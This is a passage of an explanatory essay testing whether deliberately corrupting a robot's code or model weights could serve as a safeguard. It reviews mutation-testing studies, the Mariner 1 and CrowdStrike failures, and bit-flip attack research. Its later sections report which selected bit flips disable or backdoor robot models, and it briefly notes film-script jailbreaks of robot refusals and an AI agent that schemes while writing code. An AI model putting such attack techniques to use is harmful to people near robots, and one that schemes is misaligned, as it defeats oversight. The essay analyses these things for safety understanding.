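# Corrupting a robot's control code to disable it: does sabotage work as a safeguard?

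## The proposal and the parts of a robot it would affect

A robot's control code is the set of programs that read its cameras and joint sensors, work out its next movement and send commands to its motors. Sabotage means deliberately altering a system's code or stored data so that it stops working as built. A popular suggestion is to use sabotage as a safeguard against a dangerous robot or AI system, by deleting a character or changing a value in its program so that the machine fails.

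The proposal has no standard text or recognised author. It appears as an aside in blog posts and comment threads, usually in reply to someone's worry about a robot uprising. Probably the clearest published version is Weird Things' *how to disassemble our machine overlords* (2011), a blog post that responds to the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick's predictions about intelligent machines by arguing that "we can always override their programming". The blogger, who writes software, gives two reasons. The first is that engineers understand what they build, down to the individual transistor, and can find the pattern even in large blocks of code that another program generated. The second is that millions of people have the training to change what a machine does. The post never mentions a one-character edit, and its author seems to have in mind taking machines apart and rebuilding them. The argument relies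 on a view of robots described in an older post on the same blog, Weird Things' *ok, who unplugged the matrix?* (2008), in which a robot has "only lines of code" and can approach a problem only in the one way its programming allows.

Other popular proposals don't involve the code. Commenters on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (2006) discussed disrupting the robots' power supply. One contributor to an anonymous ideas forum recommended removing the battery, under the heading *Zigzag Moiré Emojis to Control Marauding Robots*. President Trump said there would always be "a little gear" to stop a robot, a remark quoted in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The shared assumption is that whoever builds a machine keeps some simple way to stop it.

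Computer science offers a better argument for the code version of the proposal than its supporters usually give. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, drew on his years running the development of a large IBM operating system and compared programming to casting a spell. If one character is wrong, he wrote, "the magic doesn't work". The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra explained why in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988). Most familiar devices are analogue, so a small change in input makes a small change in output. A pencil pressed a little harder, for example, draws a slightly thicker line. Programs are digital, and changing a single bit of one "can have the most drastic consequences". Dijkstra went further and argued that computing could never have a meaningful measure by which small changes have small effects.

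When someone challenged that last claim, Dijkstra defended it in a note, *Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable*. He imagined a store of *n* bits in which the smallest possible change is flipping one bit. He gave every configuration of the store a value and assumed some way of measuring the distance between values. Any two configurations differ in at most *n* bits, so at most *n* single flips are needed to turn one into the other. If their values are a distance *D* apart, at least one of those flips must move the value by *D*/*n* or more. A 32-bit whole number can range from 0 to about 4.3 billion, so some single flip must change it by at least 134 million.

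Brooks was explaining why programming is hard to learn, and Dijkstra why universities should teach it as a branch of formal mathematics. Neither was proposing a way to stop robots. The sabotage proposal builds on their point that a program must be perfect to work. If so, anyone who can introduce an imperfection can stop it. The idea is attractive because a person with no hope of overpowering a robot might still manage to alter its program. But an imperfection may not stop the program. Dijkstra's reasoning establishes that changing some bits would have drastic effects, but not how many such bits there are or whether a person in a hurry would hit one.

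### From an instruction to a moving arm

The "code" of a modern robot is several things in different places. *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement from Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, gives an unusually concrete description of one machine. When somebody tells this robot to carry the bowls to the counter, the slowest part, System 2, interprets the words and the scene and produces a set of internal numbers that represent the goal. System 1 combines these numbers with images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the sensed position of the body to compute a target for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 tracks those targets while keeping the robot balanced. It sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, so it makes five rounds of corrections for each new set of targets.

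Figure reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing a sequence of 61 actions without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company didn't publish error rates or the number of attempts, so the announcement is better evidence of how the robot's control system is structured than of how reliably it works.

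The announcement also doesn't describe anything below the commands to the joints. In robots generally, small electronic units called motor controllers turn each command into electric current. They run firmware, low-level software stored on the device itself. Many robots also have a separate safety circuit that can cut power to the motors regardless of what the main computer is doing. Editing the code means something different at each of these levels.

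The deleted character belongs to source code, the text that programmers write, which is usually kept on the developer's computers. A compiler translates this text into machine instructions, which the robot stores and runs. If the deletion causes a syntax error, the compiler rejects the code and the robot keeps running the old program. If the code still compiles, somebody has to install the new version and restart the program before the change takes effect. Some robot software runs directly from text files on the robot, so an edit there doesn't need to be compiled or installed, but a program already loaded into memory generally keeps running unchanged until something restarts it.

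Editing the compiled program means changing bytes in a long file of instructions and constants that very few people can read. Settings such as speed limits and calibration values are often stored in separate files next to it. These files are easier to read and change, and altering them also counts as sabotage.

Much of Helix 02's behaviour comes from learned weights, the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does. System 0 has 10 million of them. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. A programmer could have searched that code for the part that keeps the robot upright, but the weights have no such labelled part and no characters to delete. The smallest possible edit is to flip one bit in one of the 10 million numbers. The robot still needs ordinary code to load the weights,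 feed in the camera images and pass on the results, and a saboteur could target that code instead.

Editing firmware means replacing the software stored on one device, through whatever update route its maker provided. In a robot with a separate controller for each joint, that may affect only one joint. Firmware also commonly determines whether a motor goes slack, holds its position or brakes when commands stop arriving from higher-level software. The result of sabotaging the main program can therefore depend on firmware that the saboteur never changed.

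The safety circuit is the one part that a rescuer should leave alone, because damaging it would remove a protection. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety argument for a company called RobotCorp, which has an AI agent writing code for its robots. In that argument, physical safety mechanisms are a backstop against defective code, whether the defect came from a mistake or from scheming by the agent. Hard limits on the robot's physical output hold regardless of what the agent writes, the agent cannot change safety-critical settings, and the monitoring does not depend on the software it monitors. A saboteur has to predict how the code might go wrong, which the designers of these mechanisms did not need to do.

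### Fixed rules and learned models

Both Weird Things posts describe robots that follow rules somebody wrote down, which fairly described the field for decades. Barez (2026) writes in *AI robots can go rogue* that engineers wrote a program, locked the machine in a metal cage and let it repeat its task. Fixed programs still suit much repetitive factory work. Barez argues that the robots now entering homes and hospitals run on foundation models, large networks of the kind that powers chatbots, and plan how to carry out each request on the spot. One common design is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Figure's *Helix*, the predecessor of Helix 02, was one such model. It controlled a humanoid's upper body, including individual fingers.

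Barez and his colleagues tested how reliably the built-in refusals of such models work when the models control a robot. They used only text prompts. The robots refused direct commands, such as an order to hit someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a harmful request as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog identified crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device.

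These tests are relevant to sabotage because nobody had tampered with the code. The dangerous plan came from how an intact system interpreted a sentence, so a rescuer would have found no bad rule to delete. An editor might be able to find and remove the offending instruction in a rule-following robot, but the realistic aim with a learned model is to damage the system enough that it cannot act at all.

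### Sabotage and other ways of stopping a machine

An ordinary bug is an unintended defect, though it can produce the same behaviour as a deliberate edit. A shutdown command is an instruction that the robot's own software carries out, so it requires that software to be working. An emergency stop is a control designed to halt a machine independently of its normal program. "Kill switch" is a looser term for any means, prepared in advance, for an outsider to disable a system.

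The last three all require preparation. Laurent Orseau of Google's DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, whose work the NZ Herald reported, wrote about a human operator who has to "press the big red button" on a warehouse robot. They were asking what designers should do before the robot causes any trouble. Sabotage is the remaining option when nobody has prepared or the preparations have failed.

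These categories are less distinct for AI systems without a body. Large systems run across many computers, and Axios notes that they have no single plug or red button. Companies are instead building layers of monitoring and shutdown. The software firm MuleSoft, for instance, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request or a customer's whole account, and that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its task. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers an AI system that has escaped its operators, and proposes finding the hardware it runs on and shutting that off. This could be manageable if the system occupies a few data centres, and close to impossible if copies have spread across personal computers. The closest equivalent to code sabotage is deleting a model's weights. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren takes this to be what people mean when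 they object that a rogue AI could simply be turned off.

### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the suggestion depends on four premises:

1. A small edit makes the software fail.
2. Failed software leaves the robot harmless.
3. The person who must stop the robot can make the edit and get it to run in time.
4. The robot stays disabled.

The first premise requires the software to stop working, not just behave differently. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) gives an example of a small edit that may not achieve this. Flipping one sign from plus to minus in the formula that scores an AI system's success at curing cancer may lead the system to maximise the number of cases. The software would still run competently, but towards the opposite goal.

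A contributor to the *Zigzag Moiré Emojis to Control Marauding Robots* thread identified a problem with the second premise by asking what happens if a robot's program crashes and the robot carries on with its task. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine cannot cause harm. Standing still is often a safe state, but a walking robot that stops balancing will fall, and an arm that stops moving may still be pressing on someone.

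The third premise has several requirements. Someone has to recognise the danger, which Dahlgren expects to become harder as models grow more advanced. That person then needs access to the right layer, enough knowledge to choose an edit, and a way past the maker's protections, including digital signatures that block altered code. Makers install these protections because sabotage is normally the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for example, lists how an AI project can secure itself against covert sabotage by states as an open research question. The same protections will usually also block a saboteur who means well.

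Software is easy to copy. A robot that has a clean copy of its program in storage, or whose operator can send one, may be working again within minutes after its code is corrupted.

A dependable safeguard works when needed, has a known failure rate, can be tested beforehand and does no harm of its own. Engineers call the failure rate the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the safeguard does not work when needed. The proposal succeeds only if all four premises hold on the same occasion, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise held nine times in ten, given that the ones before it had held. The proposal would then work with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and fail roughly one time in three. The failures would also differ in severity. If the edit has no effect, comes too late or gets undone, people face roughly the same danger as before.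 If the second premise fails, they face a robot that is still moving and no longer responds to its own controls.

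## Does a small edit make a program fail?

Dijkstra's argument doesn't show how many possible small changes to a program have drastic effects. Software engineers have measured this for code written by programmers, but their results don't carry over to learned weights, which contain no statements to delete.

An edit to ordinary code can have three outcomes. The computer may reject it before the program runs, in which case the old version usually keeps running. The edited program may run and do everything that matters as before. Or it may run and behave differently, with results ranging from an immediate crash to a robot that works normally but ignores its speed limit. The first premise of the sabotage argument holds only if the edit causes something close to a crash.

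### A ten-line speed controller

Suppose a wheeled robot runs the following program ten times a second to hold a steady speed, measured in metres per second.

```
1   target = read_target_speed()
2   limit = read_speed_limit()
3   if target > limit:
4       target = limit
5   actual = read_wheel_speed()
6   error = target - actual
7   change = 0.5 * error
8   change = clamp(change, -0.2, 0.2)
9   send_to_motor(change)
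10  log("speed updated")
```

Lines 1 to 4 read the requested speed and reduce it if it exceeds the limit. Lines 5 and 6 calculate the gap between that speed and the robot's current speed. Line 7 multiplies the gap by 0.5, a number called the gain, so that each pass closes half of it. Line 8 limits each change to 0.2, line 9 sends the change to the motor, and line 10 writes a log entry.

Deleting a letter from the log message changes only the message. Swapping lines 1 and 2 changes nothing, because neither line uses the other's result. But swapping lines 8 and 9 would send each change to the motor before line 8 had limited it.

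Deleting the decimal point from the gain turns 0.5 into 05. The programming language Python rejects this number, but C reads it as 5, which makes every correction ten times too large. With a target of 0.9, a robot starting from rest would climb to 0.8, overshoot to 1.0, drop back to 0.8 and keep alternating. The ride would be rough, but line 8 limits the swings and the robot still reaches its destination.

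Changing the minus sign in line 6 to a plus is far worse. The program now adds the two speeds, so the "error" is positive whenever the robot is moving forward, and each pass raises the speed by the maximum of 0.2. The robot gains 2 metres per second every second until its motors reach their limit. The speed limit doesn't help, because it applies only to the requested speed. An order to stop sets the target to zero, but a robot already moving would still speed up.

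The programming language also affects when an error takes effect. If somebody misspells "log" in line 10 of a C program, the build fails because no function has the new name. Python is an interpreted language, which means that the computer works from the text itself, and it generally looks up a name only on reaching it. The misspelled program would start, send one command to the motor and then fail. A mistake in a line that runs only in an emergency might go unnoticed for months. A missing bracket, by contrast, stops a Python file from loading at all, and the robot may have no older compiled version to run instead. Deleting a character is therefore most likely to disable a robot that runs interpreted code, but only once something restarts the program.

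Robot programs often send commands as text. *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (Gonçalves dos Santos, Hallé and Petrillo, 2025) gives the example of changing "pick" to "pic". The programming language accepts any text between quotation marks, so the program starts normally, but the robot rejects the command when it arrives.

### Mariner 1 and CrowdStrike

Mariner 1, the first American attempt to send a spacecraft to Venus, is the best-known example of a small mistake with large consequences. It lifted off on 22 July 1962 and veered off course, and a safety officer destroyed it just under five minutes after launch. Popular accounts attribute the failure to a missing hyphen, which the writer Arthur C. Clarke called the most expensive in history.

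NASA has published conflicting explanations of Mariner 1's failure. An older page, *Mariner 1*, attributes the missing-hyphen explanation to the board that reviewed the flight. The current page, also titled *Mariner 1*, rejects the hyphen explanation as an error and identifies the missing symbol as an overbar, a line drawn above the letter R in an equation. Vice's *Sometimes a typo means you need to blow up your spacecraft* also identifies it as an overbar, which an unknown engineer missed when copying out the guidance program by hand. An overbar indicates an average, so without it the program used raw readings of the rocket's motion instead of smoothed ones.

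According to both NASA accounts, the missing symbol was only one cause of the failure. The rocket's radio beacon, which supplied data on its speed, also stopped working four times, for between 1.5 and 61 seconds. During these gaps the ground receiver swept through a range of frequencies to find the signal. According to the older *Mariner 1* page, the faulty program treated this sweep as tracking data and issued a series of unnecessary course corrections. Earlier flights in the Ranger programme of Moon probes had used the same faulty logic without trouble because their beacons worked.

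Mariner 1 is weaker evidence that sabotage works as a safeguard than its reputation suggests. The symbol missing from its program had no effect until a piece of hardware failed. The program then kept issuing steering commands, but they were wrong. The safety officer destroyed the rocket using a separate destruct system that its designers had fitted, six seconds before that system would have become useless.

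The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is better evidence that sabotage can disable a machine, because the affected computers did stop working. CrowdStrike's security software runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and regularly receives files of new detection rules from the company. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule introduced in February 2024, whose definition listed 21 inputs while the code supplied only 20. This did no harm for about five months, because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input and the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a 21st input that did not exist, and the computer crashed. In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), the company apologised for causing "a widespread outage".

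Several checks had missed the mismatch. The tool that validated new rules was written for 21 inputs, the number in the definition, and all 12 automated test cases accepted anything in the last field. The program also read from the list without checking its length. CrowdStrike added that check as one of its repairs, and it would have prevented the same faulty rule from crashing the computer. Whether a small error crashes a system depends heavily on how the surrounding code handles it.

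The file that triggered the crash contained configuration data and no program code. This is some evidence that a saboteur who can change a robot's settings but not its program could still disable it. However, the file reached so many machines because CrowdStrike itself sent it through a trusted channel.

Both cases also come from a biased sample, because harmless typos don't get investigated. Measuring how often small errors matter requires introducing many of them and counting how many make a program fail.

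### What happens to random edits

Engineers already make small edits to programs in mutation testing, though for a different purpose. They make many copies of a program, introduce one small change into each and check whether the program's tests fail. A change that leaves the tested behaviour the same is called a neutral edit.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2018), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, counted the neutral edits in 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code between them. Fourteen were production software, including the search tool grep and the database redis. Four were benchmarks that testing researchers had equipped with unusually thorough tests, and four were short sorting programs. The researchers used three kinds of edit, which were to delete a statement, copy it to another place or swap it with another. They made at least 200 versions of each program with each kind,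 choosing the locations at random. They did this both in the C source and in assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from it. Their measure, mutational robustness, is a fraction:

MutRB(*P*, *T*, *M*) = (edited versions of *P* that compile and pass every test in *T*) ÷ (all edited versions of *P*)

Here *P* is the program, *T* its set of tests and *M* the set of edits the researchers apply. A value of 0 would mean that every edit either fails to compile or breaks something the tests check. The average was 36.8%, and the lowest value for any of the 22 programs was 21.2%. A separate comparison of sorting programs in different languages produced two lower values, 16.7% and 11.4%, both for programs in OCaml.

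The researchers examined 35 neutral edits to one of the sorting programs by hand to see why so many edits made no difference. All 35 versions still sorted numbers correctly. Twelve edits changed only the spacing of the output, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six added unnecessary calculations.

However, an edited program can pass its tests and still behave differently. If somebody deleted lines 3 and 4 of the speed controller, the robot would lose its speed limit, but every test that used a modest target speed would still pass. Most specialists in mutation testing see neutral edits this way, as changes in behavior that the tests miss. *Software Entropy* (2026), a theoretical work on testing, describes a program's tolerance of many edits as a sign of permissive tests, which is generally undesirable.

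Schulte and colleagues argue that weak tests cannot fully explain the result. The sorting programs provide evidence for this, because their tests exercised every instruction and 26.7% of edits were still neutral. The figure was 29.8% for the benchmarks and 43.7% for the production programs, whose tests reached on average only about 38% of the code. For software with good tests, something under 30% is probably a fairer estimate than the headline average. Fewer edits leave a program equivalent to the original on every possible input. The researchers found four earlier studies, using other kinds of edit, in which the share that did so ranged from about 6% to 10%.

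However, the researchers edited only code that the tests ran, because edits elsewhere would have passed automatically. This made failures more likely than they would be if a saboteur picked a line at random. Much of the code in a large system handles unusual situations, and an edit there may have no effect during the few minutes that matter.

A side experiment is more relevant to sabotage than the headline figure. The researchers gave a 34-line bubble sort program a test that required only that it compile and run without crashing, and 84.8% of the edits passed. With proper tests, which checked the output, only about 27% had passed. If both figures describe the same mix of edits, more than half of the edits produced a program that ran to the end and gave a wrong answer. Only about 15% prevented the program from compiling or made it crash. One small program can't settle the question for robots,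 but the result suggests that edits often affect software without stopping it.

In *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019), Harrand, Allier and colleagues repeated the main experiment with new tools on six widely used Java libraries. Of 180,207 edits, 45.5% did not compile, 13.0% compiled and passed every test, and 41.5% compiled and failed at least one test.

Harrand and colleagues report a neutral rate of 23.9%, which excludes edits that don't compile, and they treat it as confirmation of the earlier result. Schulte and colleagues included such edits in the total. By that definition, the Java rate is 13.0%, compared with 33.9% for C source code. The replication therefore confirms that neutral edits are common, but at well under half the earlier rate. Harrand and colleagues suggest that Java's stricter rules about data types may leave less room for alternatives. That strictness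 is of little use to a saboteur, because it also means that nearly half of the edits don't compile, so they never run.

Edits to heavily tested lines were about as likely to be neutral as edits to lightly tested ones. In Gson, a library from Google, one edit removed the entire body of a method that provided an optional feature. All 624 tests that used the method still passed. Harrand and colleagues also found that some neutral edits had introduced bugs in places where the tests were weak.

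Making several random edits at once to compiled code lowers the odds that the sabotage works, because a single invalid edit blocks the whole build and leaves the robot with its old program. If each edit has a 54.5% chance of compiling and the chances are independent, five edits will compile together with probability 0.545⁵, or about 5%.

### Edits to robot software

There is less evidence from robots. Much of it concerns the Robot Operating System (ROS), a standard framework that lets a robot's separate control programs exchange messages. Gonçalves dos Santos and colleagues summarise the results of an earlier tool, ROSMutation, which edits the lines of Python code that use ROS. It made 1,186 edits to 25 tutorial scripts, and the tests still passed after most of them. In a larger package, the tests caught about 41% of 1,260 edits, leaving about 59% neutral. Weak tests may explain part of this,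 but the researchers also point to ROS's own fault tolerance.

Their own experiment used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and delivers it to a place determined by its colour. They thought that ordinary mutation testing suited robots badly. Many random edits produce commands that the robot rejects or cannot physically carry out, such as lowering a box through the floor. Others are too small to affect the task, since an arm that turns 91 degrees instead of 90 may still put the box in the right place. They therefore designed 26 edits to resemble mistakes a robot programmer might make. Some reversed a rotation, others skipped a command to the gripper, and others added noise to a position reading.

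The researchers ran the tests on each edit five times. The paper's text gives detection rates of 77% to 81%, but its results table gives 85% to 92%. Depending on which figures are right, between two and six of the 26 edits escaped notice in a given run. Such high detection rates are unsurprising when people who understand the task choose the edits and the tests allow errors of only a fraction of a millimetre. But an edit counted as detected if it made the arm do the job wrongly, even if the arm still moved at full speed, for example by turning right instead of left.

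### When the saboteur chooses the edit

The figures for random edits understate what a capable saboteur could do, because a saboteur would choose which line to change. Anyone who can read the speed controller's code will see that only line 9 sends commands to the motor. Mutation testers have a standard edit that replaces a statement with a call to a function named Bomb, which crashes the program when it reaches that call. The first premise is close to certain for someone who has the source code, understands it and can install a new version.

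Few people have the source code, since it usually stays with the developer. A person who has only the compiled program, and no specialist tools or training, can't tell a motor command from a log message, so their edits are more or less random. Schulte and colleagues found that 39.6% of random edits to assembly code were neutral. Even readable code takes time to understand. The walking controller that Figure replaced with a neural network was more than 100,000 lines long, and it was one component of one robot.

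The saboteur also needs a way to test the edit, because experts regularly misjudge what a change will do. CrowdStrike's engineers had the source code, years of experience with it and several layers of automatic checks, and they still sent out a file they wrongly believed was harmless. A saboteur has to predict that a change will disable the robot, usually with less information and no chance to test it. A wrong guess could be dangerous. Someone who changed the minus sign to a plus in the speed controller, hoping to confuse the robot, would have made it accelerate when told to stop.

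The robot's own developers are the people most likely to have readable code, knowledge of it and a test system, and they can often stop the robot by simpler means. Everyone else would do better to delete the entire program, which often requires no more access than a small edit. Deletion requires no understanding of the code and doesn't risk leaving the program working as before, though it too may take effect only after a restart.

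## Does a small edit disable a robot that runs on a learned model?

A neural network's behaviour comes from arithmetic on its weights, not from statements that someone could delete. A model that has learned to slow down near people, for example, has no line of code containing that rule. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights does this dozens of times before it produces a movement, and nearly every weight contributes slightly to nearly every movement.

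A learned model can still work after some very large deletions. Engineers sometimes remove whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. *AutoPruner* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT, a research model for robot arms, still completed 85.8% of its simulated tasks after losing the eight layers that affected its movements least, but only 13.8% after losing a different eight. A person can't tell which layers the robot could spare by looking at the weights alone. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) reports that removing 63% of the weights in the model's language component cut its success on longer tasks from 93.2% to 0.8%.

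The ordinary code that loads and runs the model is a separate point of failure, and small edits affect it much as they affect other software. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which proposes a defence for neural networks, distinguishes attacks that tamper with this code from attacks that tamper with the model. In one case from *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), changing a single bit in the compiled program that ran an image classifier cut its accuracy from 87.20% to 11.00%, about the level of guessing, although the program still ran.

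The surrounding code can also stop a damaged model from acting. *Alpha* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that gets its plans as text from a language model. When the researchers corrupted that text, it failed the software's format check. Such a check catches only malformed output, so a bad plan in the right format would pass.

### One flipped bit in one weight

How much a bit flip, the change of one stored binary digit, matters to a model depends on how the robot stores its weights. Developers often use 8 bits per weight to save memory and power. Each weight becomes a whole number between −128 and 127, and a group of weights shares a scale factor that converts the whole numbers back:

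weight = stored whole number × scale

The scale is the size of the largest weight in the group divided by 127. Suppose the largest is 0.254, which makes the scale 0.002. The robot then stores a weight of 0.05 as 25, or 00011001 in binary. A single flip can turn it into any of eight other values:

| Value of the flipped bit | New stored number | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 27 | 0.054 |
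| 4 | 29 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 9 | 0.018 |
| 32 | 57 | 0.114 |
| 64 | 89 | 0.178 |
| −128 (sign bit) | −103 | −0.206 |

Flipping one bit changes the stored number by at most 64, or by 128 if it is the sign bit, so this weight always stays between −0.256 and 0.254. Some bits must matter more than others, as Dijkstra said, but even the most significant bit here can change only one weight, within that range, and the network adds that weight's contribution to thousands of others.

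Many models use 16 bits per weight instead. In one common 16-bit format, eight of the bits form an exponent, which sets the number's order of magnitude. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Later calculations with a number that large tend to overflow, which turns the model's output into error values called "not a number".

Experiments with random flips show the same difference between the formats. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about 3 bits in every 10,000 in a small language model with 8-bit weights. Only 26 of 500 trials (5.2%) ended in severe failure, although each trial could include a great many flips. *RangeGuard* (2026) used the 16-bit format and found that catastrophic failures began at far lower error rates when the errors were in exponent bits than when they were in other bits. At one low error rate, the model's performance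 fell to near guessing in 10 of 100 trials. Most single flips do much less damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a language model averaged 63.97 points across 13 tests with one random flip in a weight, and 61.92 with two flips in the same weight.

### Three selected flips and 300 random ones

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, report what they believe is the first test of such flips on models that control robots. They stored each weight in 8 bits and had simulated robot arms attempt LIBERO, a standard collection of tabletop tasks. On one set of these tasks, the unaltered model, OpenVLA, succeeded 88% of the time. After the researchers flipped three of its about 56 billion bits, chosen to do the most damage, it succeeded in none of 50 attempts.

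Flipping bits at random had little effect. With 300 random flips, the same model still succeeded 80% of the time, and it averaged 90% over five repeats with different random flips. The first premise of the sabotage argument therefore holds for this model only if the saboteur knows which bits to change.

Between one and five selected flips were enough on all four LIBERO task sets. The set with the longest tasks needed only one, though the unaltered model completed only half of those tasks. Gao and colleagues explain that a modest error at each step builds up over about 200 steps. The error may be more than modest, since by their own figures it averaged about 62% of the typical size of the model's actions.

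The number of flips needed to disable a model varied widely with how it produces movements. OpenVLA chooses each part of a movement directly from 256 options. The models π0 and π0.5 start with random numbers and refine them into a movement over ten small steps. On the same tasks, 30 selected flips roughly halved π0's success rate, and about 100 brought it to zero. π0.5's success rate fell from 93.3% to 66.7% with 30 flips, to 30% with 100, and to zero with 300. The refining steps may dampen errors, but Gao and colleagues say their tests don't establish that this explains the difference.

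These counts also depend on the attacker's method. An earlier objective needed about 1,000 flips to stop π0 from completing its tasks. When the researchers repeated the 100-flip test with five versions of their method, the model succeeded in between 2 and 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 without flips. About 100 flips is a rough guide to how fragile this model is, and a better method might need fewer.

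A second simulator gave similar results. Ten selected flips cut success on one task from 58.3% to zero, while 300 random flips lowered it to 41.7%. With 24 attempts in each condition, the random flips reduced successes from 14 to 10. That could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to call random flips entirely harmless.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm with six joints, which had to place a block in a bowl using a version of π0.5 trained on real data. The results were:

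| Condition | Successes in 20 attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 14 | 46% to 88% |
| 100 random changes | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 100 selected changes | 0 | 0% to 17% |

The gap between selected and random changes is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few attempts. However, the selected changes were also bigger, because 96 of the 100 flipped the sign bit, while the random changes were spread across all eight bit positions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from choosing the right weights and how much from changing each one by more.

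The experiments provide little evidence about whether anyone could do this to a working robot. A collaborator emulated the flips in software by writing altered values into the model, so nobody had to corrupt the memory of a robot in use. The researchers had the model's complete weights, its structure and sample observations, and they assumed that the robot's memory had no effective protection. The physical test covered one task on one arm.

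Setting a few weights to zero may badly damage one model but not another. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few weights that earlier research had identified as critical in five language models. All five became drastically worse at predicting text. They also zeroed the largest weights in five other models and found no measurable effect. One of the badly damaged models still answered 60.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

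### A failed task is not a still robot

A success rate of 0% means the robot never finished its task, but it may still have been moving the whole time. In a separate test of OpenVLA with 30 selected flips, Gao and colleagues found that 60% of its commands left the normal range and 41% reversed direction. Three flips chosen for a different purpose inverted the gripper command at 99% of steps while barely affecting the arm, so the robot would open its hand when it should close it. These figures come from comparing the commands the original and altered models gave for the same recorded observations. No robot carried out the commands, and a real one might have limits that block some of them.

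Other kinds of damage produce similar behaviour. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) found that setting many of a robot model's weights to zero made the robot fail almost all of its tasks and commit more safety violations. In *FATCAT* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues caused hardware faults in the stored model of a real robot arm. Outright crashes were rare, and most of the corrupted versions produced either erratic motion or unusable output, which makes the standard software stop.

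A saboteur who damages only a robot's high-level planner may leave it moving competently in pursuit of a meaningless plan. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent in the video game Minecraft in which a language model, the planner, breaks a task into steps and a smaller model, the controller, chooses each action. They introduced random errors into the agent's 8-bit calculations but did not change its stored weights. Errors in the planner ruined performance at a rate of about 2 in 100 million bits, but the controller kept working until the rate reached about 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher. The planner runs rarely, so one bad plan misdirects many actions, while the controller runs at every step and can correct its last mistake.

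### Guarding 3.1% of the weights

The most damaging bits lay in a small part of each model, so a maker can protect that part first. Gao and colleagues tested this by protecting 3.1% of OpenVLA's weights and choosing new bits to flip from the rest. The unaltered model succeeded 90% of the time. With this protection, it succeeded 80% of the time after three flips, 83% after ten and 60% after 100. Without protection, three flips reduced its success rate to zero. Protecting a random 3% of the weights helped very little, leaving a 10% success rate after three flips.

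The figure of 60% comes from 18 successes in 30 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 77%. The defence also doesn't work for every design. When the researchers protected 14% of the part of π0 that generates movements, the attack changed other weights instead. Gao and colleagues estimate that protecting every weight in a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory, plus time for checking.

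A very small edit may therefore stop working as soon as a maker takes the threat seriously, because the maker can rule out a three-bit edit without protecting the whole model.

### Flips that take effect only later

An edit can also leave a robot working normally until a particular object comes into view. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *FlipVLA* to have produced this behaviour with 68 selected flips in each of two robot models. In their simulations, a red mug on the table cut the success rate to between 0% and about 10%, depending on the model and tasks. In scenes with no added objects, the rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. With other objects on the table but no mug, the average success rate for each model and set of tasks fell by at most 6 points. The researchers had full access to the weights and did not test a physical robot.

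Gao and colleagues tried something similar and failed because their altered model stopped completing its tasks even when the trigger was absent. The two teams used different methods, so the failure doesn't refute the claim, but no independent group appears to have confirmed it yet.

If the claim holds up, it mostly helps attackers. An owner could in principle prepare a robot to fail on seeing a certain object, but the robot might keep moving, as it might after any other damage to its weights. Anyone who learned the trigger could also disrupt the robot. More immediately for a rescuer, watching an edited robot for a while doesn't reveal what the edit did.

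Zhao and colleagues' control experiment appears to contradict the finding that random flips are harmless. In their experiment, 68 random flips in OpenVLA-OFT reduced its success to zero in every condition. Gao and colleagues had found that 300 random flips in the same model barely changed its movements.

The likely explanation is that Zhao and colleagues used 16-bit weights. If random flips fall evenly across the 16 positions, each has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. The chance that at least one of 68 flips hits it is 1 − (15/16)⁶⁸, or about 99%. For ten flips, it is about 48%. Gao and colleagues saw the same weakness when they switched to 16-bit weights, where ten or more random flips turned the model's output into "not a number". Random damage can therefore disable a robot model that uses 16-bit weights.

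### Without the weights or the tools

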